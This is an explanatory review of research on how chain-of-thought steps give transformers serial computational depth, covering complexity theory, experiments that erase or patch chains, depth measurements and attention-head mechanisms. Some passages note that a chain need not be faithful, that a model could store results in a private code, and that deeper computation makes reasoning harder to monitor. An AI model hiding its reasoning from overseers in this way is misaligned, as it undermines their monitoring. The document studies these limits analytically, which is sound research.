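Filler tokens give a transformer more positions to compute at but no more layers, whereas a written step carries a result back to the bottom layer, so the model can process it through every layer again. Researchers have used complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, to show that if a widely held conjecture is right, a transformer can solve some tasks perfectly with a chain of thought but only guess at them with filler.

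### The depth of one forward pass

The usual method treats the model as a circuit, a network of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time, so depth measures how many steps have to happen in sequence.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one forward pass corresponds to a circuit whose depth doesn't grow with the input. Longer inputs and filler tokens only make the circuit wider. If the model's numbers are precise enough to count over the whole input, a pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Nearly all known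 results about transformers without a chain of thought place them inside this class, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting, as well as some tasks that people do step by step. For example, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer of constant depth can add up a long list of numbers modulo a fixed number. The model can count everything at once, whereas a person would keep a running total. We therefore can't tell from the way people solve a task whether a transformer needs written steps for it.

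### A product that resists counting

Suppose five cups stand in a row. Move p takes the third cup and puts it first, and move q takes the fifth cup and puts it third. The moves p, q, p, q give:

| Move | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| p | C A B D E |
| q | C A E B D |
| p | E C A B D |
| q | E C D A B |

The moves p, p, q, q give B C D E A instead. Both sequences contain two of each move, so counting the moves isn't enough to find the answer.

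We can still go faster than one move at a time by combining neighbouring moves in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes three rounds for 8 moves and seven for 128. But the number of rounds grows with the input, so a circuit of fixed depth can only handle inputs up to a certain length this way. Most complexity theorists believe that no constant-depth circuit can avoid this limit, though nobody has proved it.

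The moves p and q belong to A5, the group of all 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The standard test case for the theory is finding the result of a long sequence of these rearrangements.

### How much a chain adds, by length

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers can solve with chains of different lengths. If CoT(*t*) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens for an input of length *n*, their main result includes

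$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side means that *t* written tokens are enough for anything a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, can do in about *t* steps. In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention to look up what the machine last stored at each place in its memory. The right side limits what a chain can do by the memory a Turing machine would need to do the same computation.

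| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most problems that need logarithmic memory |
| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, including the cups task |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A very short chain may add nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help. Their positive results also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture.

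Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for transformers with fixed numerical precision. With *T* written tokens, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. They also trained models on four tasks. The models learned modular addition without a chain. For composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, they needed either a chain or many layers, and with a chain a few layers were enough.

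Li and colleagues' proofs suggest that the extra depth comes from results that the model writes and reads back, so text with the form of a chain but no such results would add no depth. This conclusion is narrower than their own suggestion, prompted by the finding that faulty demonstrations still help, that the form of a chain matters at least as much as its content.

### The ceiling of a task

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that a particular trained model needs its chain. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, address this by asking how well any transformer, trained in any way, could do without the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it:

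$$\text{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr\,[\,C(x,r) = y(x)\,]$$

Here *x* is a random question of length *n*, *y*(*x*) is its correct answer, *r* is a string of random bits, and *C* ranges over circuits with depth at most *d* and at most *n*ˢ gates. Both *d* and *s* must stay fixed as *n* grows, because a large enough circuit could store the answers to all questions of any single length.

He and colleagues call a task serial if the accuracy ceiling for shallow circuits stays below 100%, and maximally serial if that ceiling is no better than guessing. Random products in A5 are maximally serial, with a ceiling of 1/60. Products in S5, which contains all 120 rearrangements of five objects, are serial but not maximally serial. A shallow circuit can tell whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the answers and doubles the chance of a correct guess. The ceiling also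 depends on the distribution of questions. If almost every A5 question had at most three moves that changed anything, a shallow circuit could find those moves and solve nearly all the questions.

The proofs of all three theorems use the fact that a transformer run a constant number of times is still a circuit of constant depth, because we can stack the circuits for the separate passes.

The necessity theorem concerns a model that writes its chain normally and then has the chain replaced by something that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a repeat of the question. The passes that wrote the chain then no longer affect the answer. The answer depends only on one shallow step that produces the replacement and one pass that produces the answer, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

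The depth theorem concerns who or what could have written the chain. Suppose a shallow process writes chains whose distribution differs from the model's by η, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If we give the model these chains instead of its own, its accuracy falls by at most η. But the necessity theorem applies to the replacement chains, so

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta$$

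A model that gets 90% of long A5 products right must therefore write chains that differ by at least 0.88 from anything a shallow process could write. Its tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

The locality theorem concerns the final answer, which the model produces in one pass from the question and the finished chain. A shallow circuit must therefore be able to compute the answer equally well from the same text. The KV cache doesn't change this, because one pass over the text can rebuild the entire cache.

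None of these theorems requires the chain to be faithful, or even readable, so a model could record its intermediate results in a private code. He and colleagues also show that the theorems hold if a model feeds back vectors instead of tokens. The model therefore needs to return its results to the bottom layer, but not necessarily in words.

### Small transformers on tasks with a known ceiling

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers to compute products in four groups. Some models learned to write the running product after every element, like the rows of the cups table. Others had to answer in a single pass, although training still gave them the correct running product as a target at every position. Z60 is addition modulo 60. In A4 × Z5, order matters but a shallow solution exists. The figures are approximate percentages of correct answers for four-layer models.

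| Group | Ceiling | With chain | Chain erased | Trained without a chain, 128 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 100 |
| A4 × Z5 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 25 |
| S5 | 1.7 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| A5 | 1.7 | 100 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

On A5, the models with a chain scored 100% at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, accuracy dropped to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.67% expected from guessing. Models trained on 32 elements with reinforcement learning on final answers also depended on their chains, scoring 71–80% with them and 1.4–1.9% without.

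Models that answered in one pass could handle short products. He and colleagues measured how far into a sequence each model could track the running product with at least 90% accuracy at every position up to that point. The limit was about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight. These limits hardly changed with longer inputs. This is the most direct evidence of the depth limit in a trained model, because every model had the same detailed training targets and those with more layers got further.

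### Reasoning models without their chains

They then gave A5 products to Qwen3 models in words. The 60 elements became orientations of an object, and the prompt described what each rotation did. The models could write at most 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and in one condition filler of the same length replaced that reasoning before the model had to answer. The control tasks included counting marked items in a longer text. For Qwen3-32B, the percentages of correct answers with the chain and with filler were:

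| Task | *n* = 4 | *n* = 8 | *n* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62 → 1 | 29 → 1 | 4 → 2 |
| Z60 | 60 → 1 | 14 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 65 → 3 | 24 → 1 | 4 → 3 |
| Counting | 99 → 97 | 97 → 38 | 97 → 17 |

The model clearly depended on the chain for A5, but it also depended on the chain for the two groups with a ceiling of 100%. He and colleagues had expected filler to cause almost no loss on those groups or on counting, and they report that they were wrong.

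Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark by 52 to 60 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and three smaller models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, leaving it between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and 69 on the 2025 one. Random tokens, a repeated question and an empty chain lowered accuracy by similar amounts. On the same benchmark, results were similar for most of the 22 Qwen3 checkpoints trained further with reinforcement learning, including some that received random rewards. The main comparison excludes three of the checkpoints because their forced answers ignored the chain completely.

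When Qwen3-32B had only the first part of its chain to work from, it answered correctly about as often as that part already contained the correct answer. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 13%, 33% and 60% with the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its chain. The correct answer already appeared in 16%, 38% and 68% of these partial chains, though a number can also appear by chance. The model apparently couldn't finish many of the partial solutions in its layers, without writing the remaining steps.

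Shuffling whole sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. A model can copy the answer if it finds the sentence that states it, as with the golden chains in Bao and colleagues' tests. The order may still have mattered when the model was writing the sentences.

Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy to the level of an empty chain, even though the answer string still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He et al. argue that a single pass can't put the tokens back in order because that work is serial. But in their appendix, they construct two transformers that write identical chains, and shuffling the tokens leaves one at 100% accuracy and drops the other to chance. A drop in accuracy after shuffling may therefore show only how a particular model reacts to scrambled text.

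### What the ceiling can explain

The 1/60 ceiling depends on the unproved assumption that, for every long enough input length, any constant-depth circuit gets at least one A5 product wrong. This is slightly stronger than the standard conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain the class NC¹, whose circuits have logarithmic depth. Under the standard conjecture, the ceiling would still hold for infinitely many input lengths.

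The assumption rules out only perfect circuits, so He and colleagues also have to show that a circuit can't do well on average. They disguise an arbitrary product *g*₁…*g*ₙ as a random one by inserting random elements *h* that mostly cancel out:

$$\tilde g_i = h_{i-1}^{-1}\, g_i\, h_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tilde g_1 \cdots \tilde g_n = h_0^{-1}\,(g_1 \cdots g_n)\, h_n$$

If a circuit were right noticeably more often than 1 time in 60 on random inputs, we could run it on many disguised copies of any product in parallel, undo the disguise on each answer, and identify the true product from the pattern of errors. All of this takes constant depth, so we would have a circuit that we assumed doesn't exist.

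The ceiling describes what happens as inputs grow, so it is little help in explaining failures on short ones. A two-layer model tracked eight A5 elements in one pass, so limited depth is unlikely to be why Qwen3-32B, which is far deeper, fails on four without a chain. For MATH-500 and AIME, the ceiling is unknown, and there is no obvious way to make the problems longer without changing what they test. He and colleagues treat the remaining accuracy on these benchmarks as the share of problems that need no serial computation. It is safer to treat it as the share that these models could solve under these conditions.

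Unfamiliarity may explain much of the rest. A model that has learned to answer after reasoning may do badly when it has to answer after a page of filler. On parity, deciding whether a row of bits has an odd number of ones, small models trained with a chain scored 100%, but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when the chain was erased. Yet 15 of 18 models trained to answer in one pass scored at least 99.7%. The theorems set an upper limit on accuracy without a chain, and a model that depends on its chain can score far below that limit when the chain is removed.

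The gains from filler don't conflict with the theorems either. Filler can raise accuracy up to the ceiling, and a model that answers directly is often below it. Pfau and colleagues' 3SUM task can be done in parallel, and the equations on which filler helped DeepSeek V3 took few enough steps to fit within its layers. According to He and colleagues, filler recovers the benefit of a chain only on tasks with a ceiling of 100%. That is right for the full benefit, but filler could still provide part of it on a serial task.

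### Measuring the depth of real models

The theory treats depth as a constant without giving its value. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to calculate it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one interpretable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens.

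Depth here means the number of basic steps a network must carry out one after another. A multiplication or an activation function counts as one step, and adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, because pairs can be added in parallel. A small layer that multiplies four inputs by weights, sums the products and applies an activation function therefore has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the totals range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. The figure for the largest comes from

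$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, or less than 0.2% at the maximum length, so even thousands of filler tokens add almost no depth. Each written token, by contrast, can add the depth of a whole pass.

These figures are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. They also count arithmetic operations, which are much smaller than steps of reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, a residual stream *d* numbers wide and a text of *S* tokens:

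$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

For the eight-layer model that tracked about 110 elements of A5, this gives a depth of about 480. Combining 110 elements in pairs takes seven rounds, so if the model worked in roughly this way, each round of multiplication used dozens of basic operations.

Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as interpretable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human-readable material, even if later training makes the chain hard to follow. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate the depth before training a model, but it means a low depth doesn't guarantee a readable chain. By their measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Models that feed back vectors instead of tokens could have far greater depth, because it grows with every hidden step.

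The depth of closed models is mostly secret. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, have computation graphs within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, and that greater depth could be one reason, though the cause is unclear.

### Steps that make a task easier to learn

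The depth limit probably can't explain all of the gain. A typical school word problem takes a few operations, and large models have dozens of layers, so one pass may well be deep enough for many of the problems that models fail when they answer directly. Written steps may also help because a model learns each step much more easily in training than it learns the whole calculation.

Some of He and colleagues' less prominent results support this. Small models trained only on the final answers did no better than guessing on any of the four groups. They failed even at adding eight numbers modulo 60, which models of the same kind solved in one pass if training also gave them the running totals. Training with filler in place of the chain failed as well. A shallow solution existed, but the models didn't find it without seeing the intermediate results.

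In another experiment, four-layer models were trained to write either every running product in A5 or every second one. Those that wrote every product scored 100%, while the others did no better than guessing. This failure looks more like a problem of learning than of depth, because a four-layer model can combine far more than two elements in one pass. He and colleagues present the result as evidence that the chain has to grow with the input, but a chain with half the products also grows with the input.

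Written steps may help by reducing the number of cases a model has to learn. There are about 170 trillion sequences of eight elements from A5, but only 3,600 ways to combine a running product with the next element. A model that writes every product can learn those 3,600 cases and reuse them at each step. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, cite a theoretical result that if a model applies the same rule at every step, the number of training examples it needs can depend on the complexity of one step rather than the length of the chain.

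Huang and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent can find such a rule. They studied a one-layer transformer on problems that give a starting value and a list of actions, each turning one variable's value into the next variable's value. When trained with a chain, the model learns to attend to the value it has just written and to the next action. This works even for groups like S5, where computing products is outside TC⁰ if the usual conjecture holds. Earlier proofs of this kind covered only tasks that a transformer could in principle solve without a chain.

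They also found that the task affects how far this skill extends to longer problems. If exactly one action leads from any value to any other, a model trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. If many actions have the same effect on a given value, the model's attention spreads to irrelevant actions, and it can only solve problems up to a constant multiple of the training length. Each round of training the model on its own longer chains doubles the length it can solve. The proofs concern a very simplified transformer, but experiments on the same kind of task matched them.

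Learning can also favour written steps because of what tends to appear together in training text. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why Think Step by Step?*, studied this with networks of related variables. Suppose many documents mention A with B, and many others mention B with C, but almost none mention A with C. A model can learn both local relationships well and still estimate C badly when it is given only A. If C depends on A only through B, the correct estimate is

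$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(B \mid A)\, P(C \mid B)$$

When the model writes a value for B and then predicts C from it, it uses two relationships it has learned instead of one that rarely appeared in its training data. Two such steps need little depth, so writing them can help even when a single pass would be deep enough. This explanation also fits the results of Pengmei and colleagues, whose models could answer two-step questions about new entities only if they had learned to write the steps.

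Prystawski and colleagues proved that working through intermediate variables reduces error when the variables form a simple chain. They then trained language models on more complicated networks, showing them only some of the variables in each sample. Writing the intermediate variables helped only when each sample contained closely related variables. With such samples, models that wrote intermediate steps also needed much less training data than models that saw all the variables at once.

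## How attention heads compute and read the written steps

In theory, a transformer gains depth by writing results down and reading them back. We can find out how a trained model does this by looking at which positions its attention heads read from and what they copy. The process is clearest in a two-layer model whose only task is to update a running result.

### The iteration head

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained small transformers on tasks in which the model goes through a list and updates a state after each item:

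$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the *t*th item in the list, *s*ₜ is the state after that item, and *F* is the update rule. For parity, the items are bits, the state starts at 0, and *F* adds each new bit to the state modulo 2, so the last state is 1 if the number of ones is odd. The model receives the bits and an end marker, then writes every state in order as its chain of thought.

To write a new state, the model needs the last state and the next bit. The last state is easy to get, because it is the token the model has just written, at the current position. Finding the next bit is harder, because its location depends on how many states the model has already written. Two layers can solve this with a mechanism that Cabannes and colleagues call an iteration head:

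1. The attention head in layer 1 attends to the end marker and copies its position.
2. The MLP block in layer 1 subtracts the marker's position from the current position and adds 1, which gives the position of the next bit.
3. The attention head in layer 2 attends to that position and copies the bit.
4. The MLP block in layer 2 combines the bit with the last state to get the new state.

Suppose the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1. They occupy positions 1 to 4, and the end marker is at position 5.

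| Current position | Last state, held there | Position to look up | Bit found | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (start) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, for example, the model has just written the state 1 at position 7. It looks up position 3, finds another 1, and writes 0, because 1 + 1 is 0 modulo 2. The last state is 1, the correct parity for three ones.

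Trained models with one head per layer learned this mechanism. As the models wrote the states, the layer-1 head attended almost entirely to the end marker and the layer-2 head to the matching bit, whatever the bits were. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers blocked all other attention routes, but fell close to chance when they blocked either head from attending to its main target.

This is strong evidence about how the model finds the next bit. The evidence that it uses the last written state is less direct, because the model gets that state without using attention. But with the other routes blocked, that state is the obvious source of information about the earlier bits.

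Parity also shows why we can't identify the mechanism from the text. A transformer with one layer can't form an iteration head, yet Cabannes and colleagues found that it could also learn to write correct parity chains. Parity depends only on the number of ones, so a model could in principle compute each state directly from the bits, without using the previous state, and still write the same chain.

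### When the head forms, and how it transfers

The layer-1 head formed more reliably than the layer-2 head. It almost always learned to find the end marker, except when all the training inputs were very short. The layer-2 head varied more, especially in models with a narrow residual stream, where the position subtraction is hard to learn. Some of these models got around this difficulty by storing each bit together with the previous one in layer 1, so layer 2 only had to attend to every second position.

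Cabannes and colleagues also used a task in which the order of the items matters, with the rule

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{11}$$

On this task, two-layer models with a chain of thought clearly outperformed both one-layer models with a chain and two-layer models without one. Surprisingly, the two-layer models learned this rule faster than parity. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that parity is slower to learn because it has so many possible solutions that training pulls the model towards several at once.

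The iteration head carried over from one task to another. It formed within 200 epochs (passes through the training data) of training on the multiplication rule. When the researchers then switched the training data to parity, the model solved parity within another 30 epochs, compared with about 1,000 when trained on parity alone. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to copy bits and then retrained only its layer-2 MLP on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs. This suggests that the attention heads fetch the inputs and the last MLP applies the rule.

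They think code and mathematics in the training data may give large models similar reusable circuits. That is plausible, but results from a model with two heads are weak evidence for it.

### Parallel routes in Llama-2 7B

Dutta and colleagues looked for such mechanisms in Llama-2 7B, a full-sized language model from 2023. It is far weaker than current models, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but they still show how much messier the mechanisms are in a model trained on ordinary text.

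Because the puzzles were about invented creatures, the model could not rely on remembered facts. The full puzzle about Max the lempus also includes the statement that tumpuses are bright, and the question is whether Max is bright. After six worked examples, the model wrote five short sentences. Dutta and colleagues divided each sentence into two subtasks, choosing the subject and completing the sentence, and numbered the ten subtasks from 0 to 9.

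| Sentence | Choosing the subject | Completing the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a lempus. | 0: decision | 1: copying |
| Lempuses are tumpuses. | 2: decision | 3: copying |
| Max is a tumpus. | 4: decision | 5: inference |
| Tumpuses are bright. | 6: decision | 7: copying |
| Max is bright. | 8: decision | 9: inference |

The heads that mattered for inference were enough for all ten subtasks, although the researchers had expected separate groups of heads for deciding, copying and inferring. Keeping about 400 of Llama-2 7B's 1,024 heads preserved more than 90% of its accuracy. On subtask 9, keeping 361 heads preserved 91% of the accuracy, while on subtask 5, the first real inference, keeping 549 preserved 93%. Both are a large share of the model's heads, unlike the compact circuit in the two-layer transformers.

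The heads' function changed near layer 16, halfway up the stack. In the lower half, heads moved information between related names. A probe given the states of two names could detect whether the puzzle linked them, most accurately between layers 10 and 15. A linear probe failed at this, so the more complex probe may have worked out part of the relationship itself. Above layer 16, heads relied increasingly on which words followed each other in the prompt, and less on associations from pretraining. All the heads that wrote the answer to a subtask into the last position were at layer 16 or higher.

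Dutta and colleagues then traced each answer backwards. They checked which positions the answer-writing heads attended to, which lower heads had put the relevant content there, and so on down the stack. The answers came from three places:

- **The question.** Heads collected words from here throughout the chain.
- **The text the model had already written.** Heads read from it in subtasks 4, 5, 8 and 9, which are the two inferences and the decision before each one. Subtask 5 had the most such heads.
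- **The worked examples.** These sometimes used the same invented name in a different role, so a head could copy the right word for the wrong reason. Such heads were mostly in the lower half of the model, and they became rarer as the chain went on.

This rules out the simplest versions of both the causal and the non-causal account, at least for this model. In subtask 5, the model has to complete "Max is a" with "tumpus", a word that appears both in the question and in the sentence the model has just written. Some heads read the word from the written sentence, so the model does not ignore its chain. But other heads read it from the question, so the answer doesn't have to pass through the chain. Changing only the written copy might therefore have no effect on the answer.

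The written text also affects what heads attend to in the question. To complete "Lempuses are", a head can copy "tumpuses" from the question, but the written word "Lempuses" determines which fact is relevant. The iteration head similarly combines new information from the question with what the model last wrote. A route that starts in the question can therefore still depend on the written steps.

Dutta and colleagues show that the routes exist, and they describe their findings as a strong answer to whether models use their written reasoning. But they traced attention and readable tokens without cutting the routes one at a time, so we don't know how much each route contributed. They also left out the MLP blocks and tested only one fixed template.

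### Written values as program variables

A later paper, *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), compares a written intermediate result to a program variable, which stores a value for later instructions to use. When the experimenters changed a written value, the final output changed accordingly. This is evidence that later computation reads the value, which the tracing in Llama-2 could not establish.

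Removing the tokens that held no results did not lower performance, and the intermediate values could be stored in different forms. On these tasks, the chain of thought seems to help mainly by storing those values, with the wording around them mattering little.

### Moving states from a chain into a direct answer

Researchers can also copy the internal states a model computes during a chain into a run that has no chain. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran each GSM8K question twice, once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and once with a prompt for the answer alone. They copied the state at one token of the chain into the same layer of the answer-only run, replacing the state at the last position of the prompt. The model then continued without further intervention for up to 400 tokens.

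| Model | Direct answer correct | Chain of thought correct | At least one patch gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 84.6 | 99.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8 | 89.2 | 99.7 |

In the last column, a question counts if any one of its patches worked, so the figure is not an accuracy score. The researchers tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers, which comes to more than 2,000 patches for a typical question, and someone who didn't already have the answer couldn't tell which patch to trust. A single patch succeeded between 18% and 35% of the time, depending on the model and layer. In LLaMA, when the original chain had ended in a wrong answer, an average of 12.6% of patches succeeded.

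What the model wrote after a patch matters even more for the interpretation. The prompt told it not to show its steps, but many patches made it show them anyway. These are the results for LLaMA:

| Output after the patch | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 62.5 |
| Equations only | 51.8 |
| One abbreviated step | 36.6 |
| Answer only | 10.8 |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, hardly more often than the 8.7% it scored without a patch. Most of the successes came from runs in which the model wrote a new chain. In one question, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The original chain multiplied 200 by 0.145 instead of 1.45 and got a total of 229 fruits. After a patch from the word "find", the model wrote that 45% of 200 is 90, that George has 290 pears, and that he has 490 fruits in total. The patch led the model to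 redo the written steps correctly rather than supplying a hidden answer of 490.

States from early in the chain were more useful than later ones, which supports this reading. In LLaMA, patches from the first quarter of the chain succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter. When the model had enough room to write, patching from the best single location in the first quarter, the same one for every question, solved 71% to 80% of the questions. No location in the other quarters solved more than 24%. States that early can't contain results read from later steps, because the model hadn't written those steps yet.

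Patching in states from verbs worked best, with a success rate of 41.8% in LLaMA, while states from calculated results succeeded only 19.2% of the time. Patches from verbs led to full written reasoning 30% of the time, whereas patches from numbers mostly made the model output a number immediately. These results are compatible with the finding that the tokens holding results are the important ones, because the two experiments measure different things. A model needs the stored values to finish a calculation. Here the model had been told to answer at once, so the patch had to start it reasoning, and the numbers were still available in the question.

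Mehrafarin and colleagues also took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced each state with a random vector of the same magnitude. The answer was still correct in 20.7% of cases. So roughly a fifth of the successes didn't depend on anything from the chain, perhaps because any large disturbance can stop the model from following the instruction to answer immediately. The other successes show that the states carry useful information, but not that the model reads its written steps, since the patched run contains none.

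### Directions built with the correct answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, film recommendations and GSM8K. For each task, they trained a probe to distinguish states whose patches worked from those whose patches failed. Given one of each, the probes ranked the successful state higher 84% of the time in LLaMA and 80% in Qwen, on average. Probes trained on one task also did better than chance on nearly all the others, so the successful states share something across tasks.

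For each question, the researchers then averaged the successful states (*c*⁺) and the failed ones (*c*⁻) and combined them:

$$d = c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-}$$

They rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point along *d*, keeping its length the same, and let the model continue. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Method | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46 | 52 |
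| Chain of thought | 69 | 77 |
| Direction built for the question | 85 | 86 |
| Average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |

With the question's own direction, the models wrote about 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 for LLaMA and 245 for Qwen when they wrote a chain of thought. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that models can reach this level of accuracy with fewer tokens than a chain of thought uses.

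However, the comparison is unfair because the method uses the correct answer, which neither prompt contains. To build each direction, the researchers had to generate the chain, patch its states one at a time, and compare the results with the correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, some states will push the model towards "yes" and others towards "no". Subtracting the states that push towards the wrong answer from those that push towards the correct one may produce a direction that simply points to the correct answer, even if the model never solved the problem.

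The gain disappeared when the researchers averaged the directions across a task or trained a separate model to predict the direction from the direct prompt. A state that leads quickly to the right answer exists for most questions, but nobody has found a way to reach it without the chain and the answer.

The text also remained important for calculation. The rotation removed the prose around the steps, but LLaMA still wrote the steps on arithmetic. With the direction, it wrote an average of 39 tokens on GSM8K, mostly short equations such as "$21 + $50 = $71", compared with only three on Boolean expressions.

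### Moving the outputs of attention heads

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* describes a more selective transfer, which moves only the outputs of individual heads. The test used a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 32 word problems from SVAMP. The researchers took head outputs from each token of the chain and inserted them into the direct run where the answer begins. They then measured how closely the direct run's next-token predictions matched those of the run with a chain.

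Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect. The researchers therefore grouped the tokens by part of speech, picked the most influential heads for each group, and patched all of these heads at once. This moved the predictions substantially towards those of the chain run. Patching in head outputs from a different problem's chain also helped, though less, and patching in random values did not.

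The other problem's chain had different numbers, so that part of the effect can't come from relevant intermediate results. The paper attributes it to reusable patterns that support reasoning, but it could also come from just the format of a worked solution. The additional effect of using the same problem may involve its intermediate results, but we can't tell from the transfer whether the heads had read those results from the text or received them from computation inside the layers.

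Disabling the selected heads throughout the chain reduced the number of correct answers from 21 of 32 to none, while disabling random heads left 12 correct. But disabling heads selected for their response to random values left only four or nine correct, depending on the selection measure. Part of the drop may therefore come from choosing heads that are easily disturbed, whatever their role in reasoning.

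### Features with and without a chain

Sparse autoencoders allow a finer comparison, because researchers can transfer or suppress single features. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) combined them with activation patching on mathematics problems. In large enough models, a chain of thought reduced the number of active features, and the active ones had more effect on the output. The paper concludes that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful, but a feature can strongly affect the answer whether or not the text mentions what it represents. The feature's information could also have come from the question instead of the written steps.

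*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) applied the method to a model trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it relied on a few strongly active features, however difficult the problem was. Without written reasoning, the activity was spread over more features and varied with the problem. Suppressing the most active features consistently damaged the mathematical formatting and the box around the final answer. In the reasoning mode, the model also wrote longer text, with more comments on its own thinking but less information. The features that support reasoning are therefore hard to separate from those that control the form of the output, and the effects on the text don't show whether the model reads that text when it answers.

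## Steps computed inside the model and never written

Models can do some multi-step reasoning within a single forward pass. Written steps can raise accuracy only on questions the model can't answer without them, so the limits of this internal reasoning help explain what written steps add. Researchers have mostly studied internal reasoning with questions that chain facts together, because each step is then a lookup with a known result.

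### Looking up two facts in one pass

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model needs two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the middle item that the question never names. In general, a question with *k* steps (or "hops") starts from an entity *e*₀ and applies *k* relations in turn:

$$e_{i+1} = r_i(e_i), \quad i = 0, \dots, k-1$$

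Here *e*₀ is Dallas, *e*₁ is Texas and *e*₂ is Austin. If a model takes these steps in order within one pass, earlier layers should represent Texas, and later layers should use that representation to find Austin.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found this order in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) using Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal state into a separate prompt and has the model generate a description of its contents. Early layers resolved the bridge entity, and later layers used it to complete the inference. The second step was weaker. Pan and colleagues cite another 2024 study in which Llama-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply the second fact to it.

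Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas question through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. One path from the Dallas features to the Austin features ran through a group of features for Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the answer depended on a bridge entity that never appeared in the text. They also found a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model seems to have combined a real two-step lookup with a memorised association.

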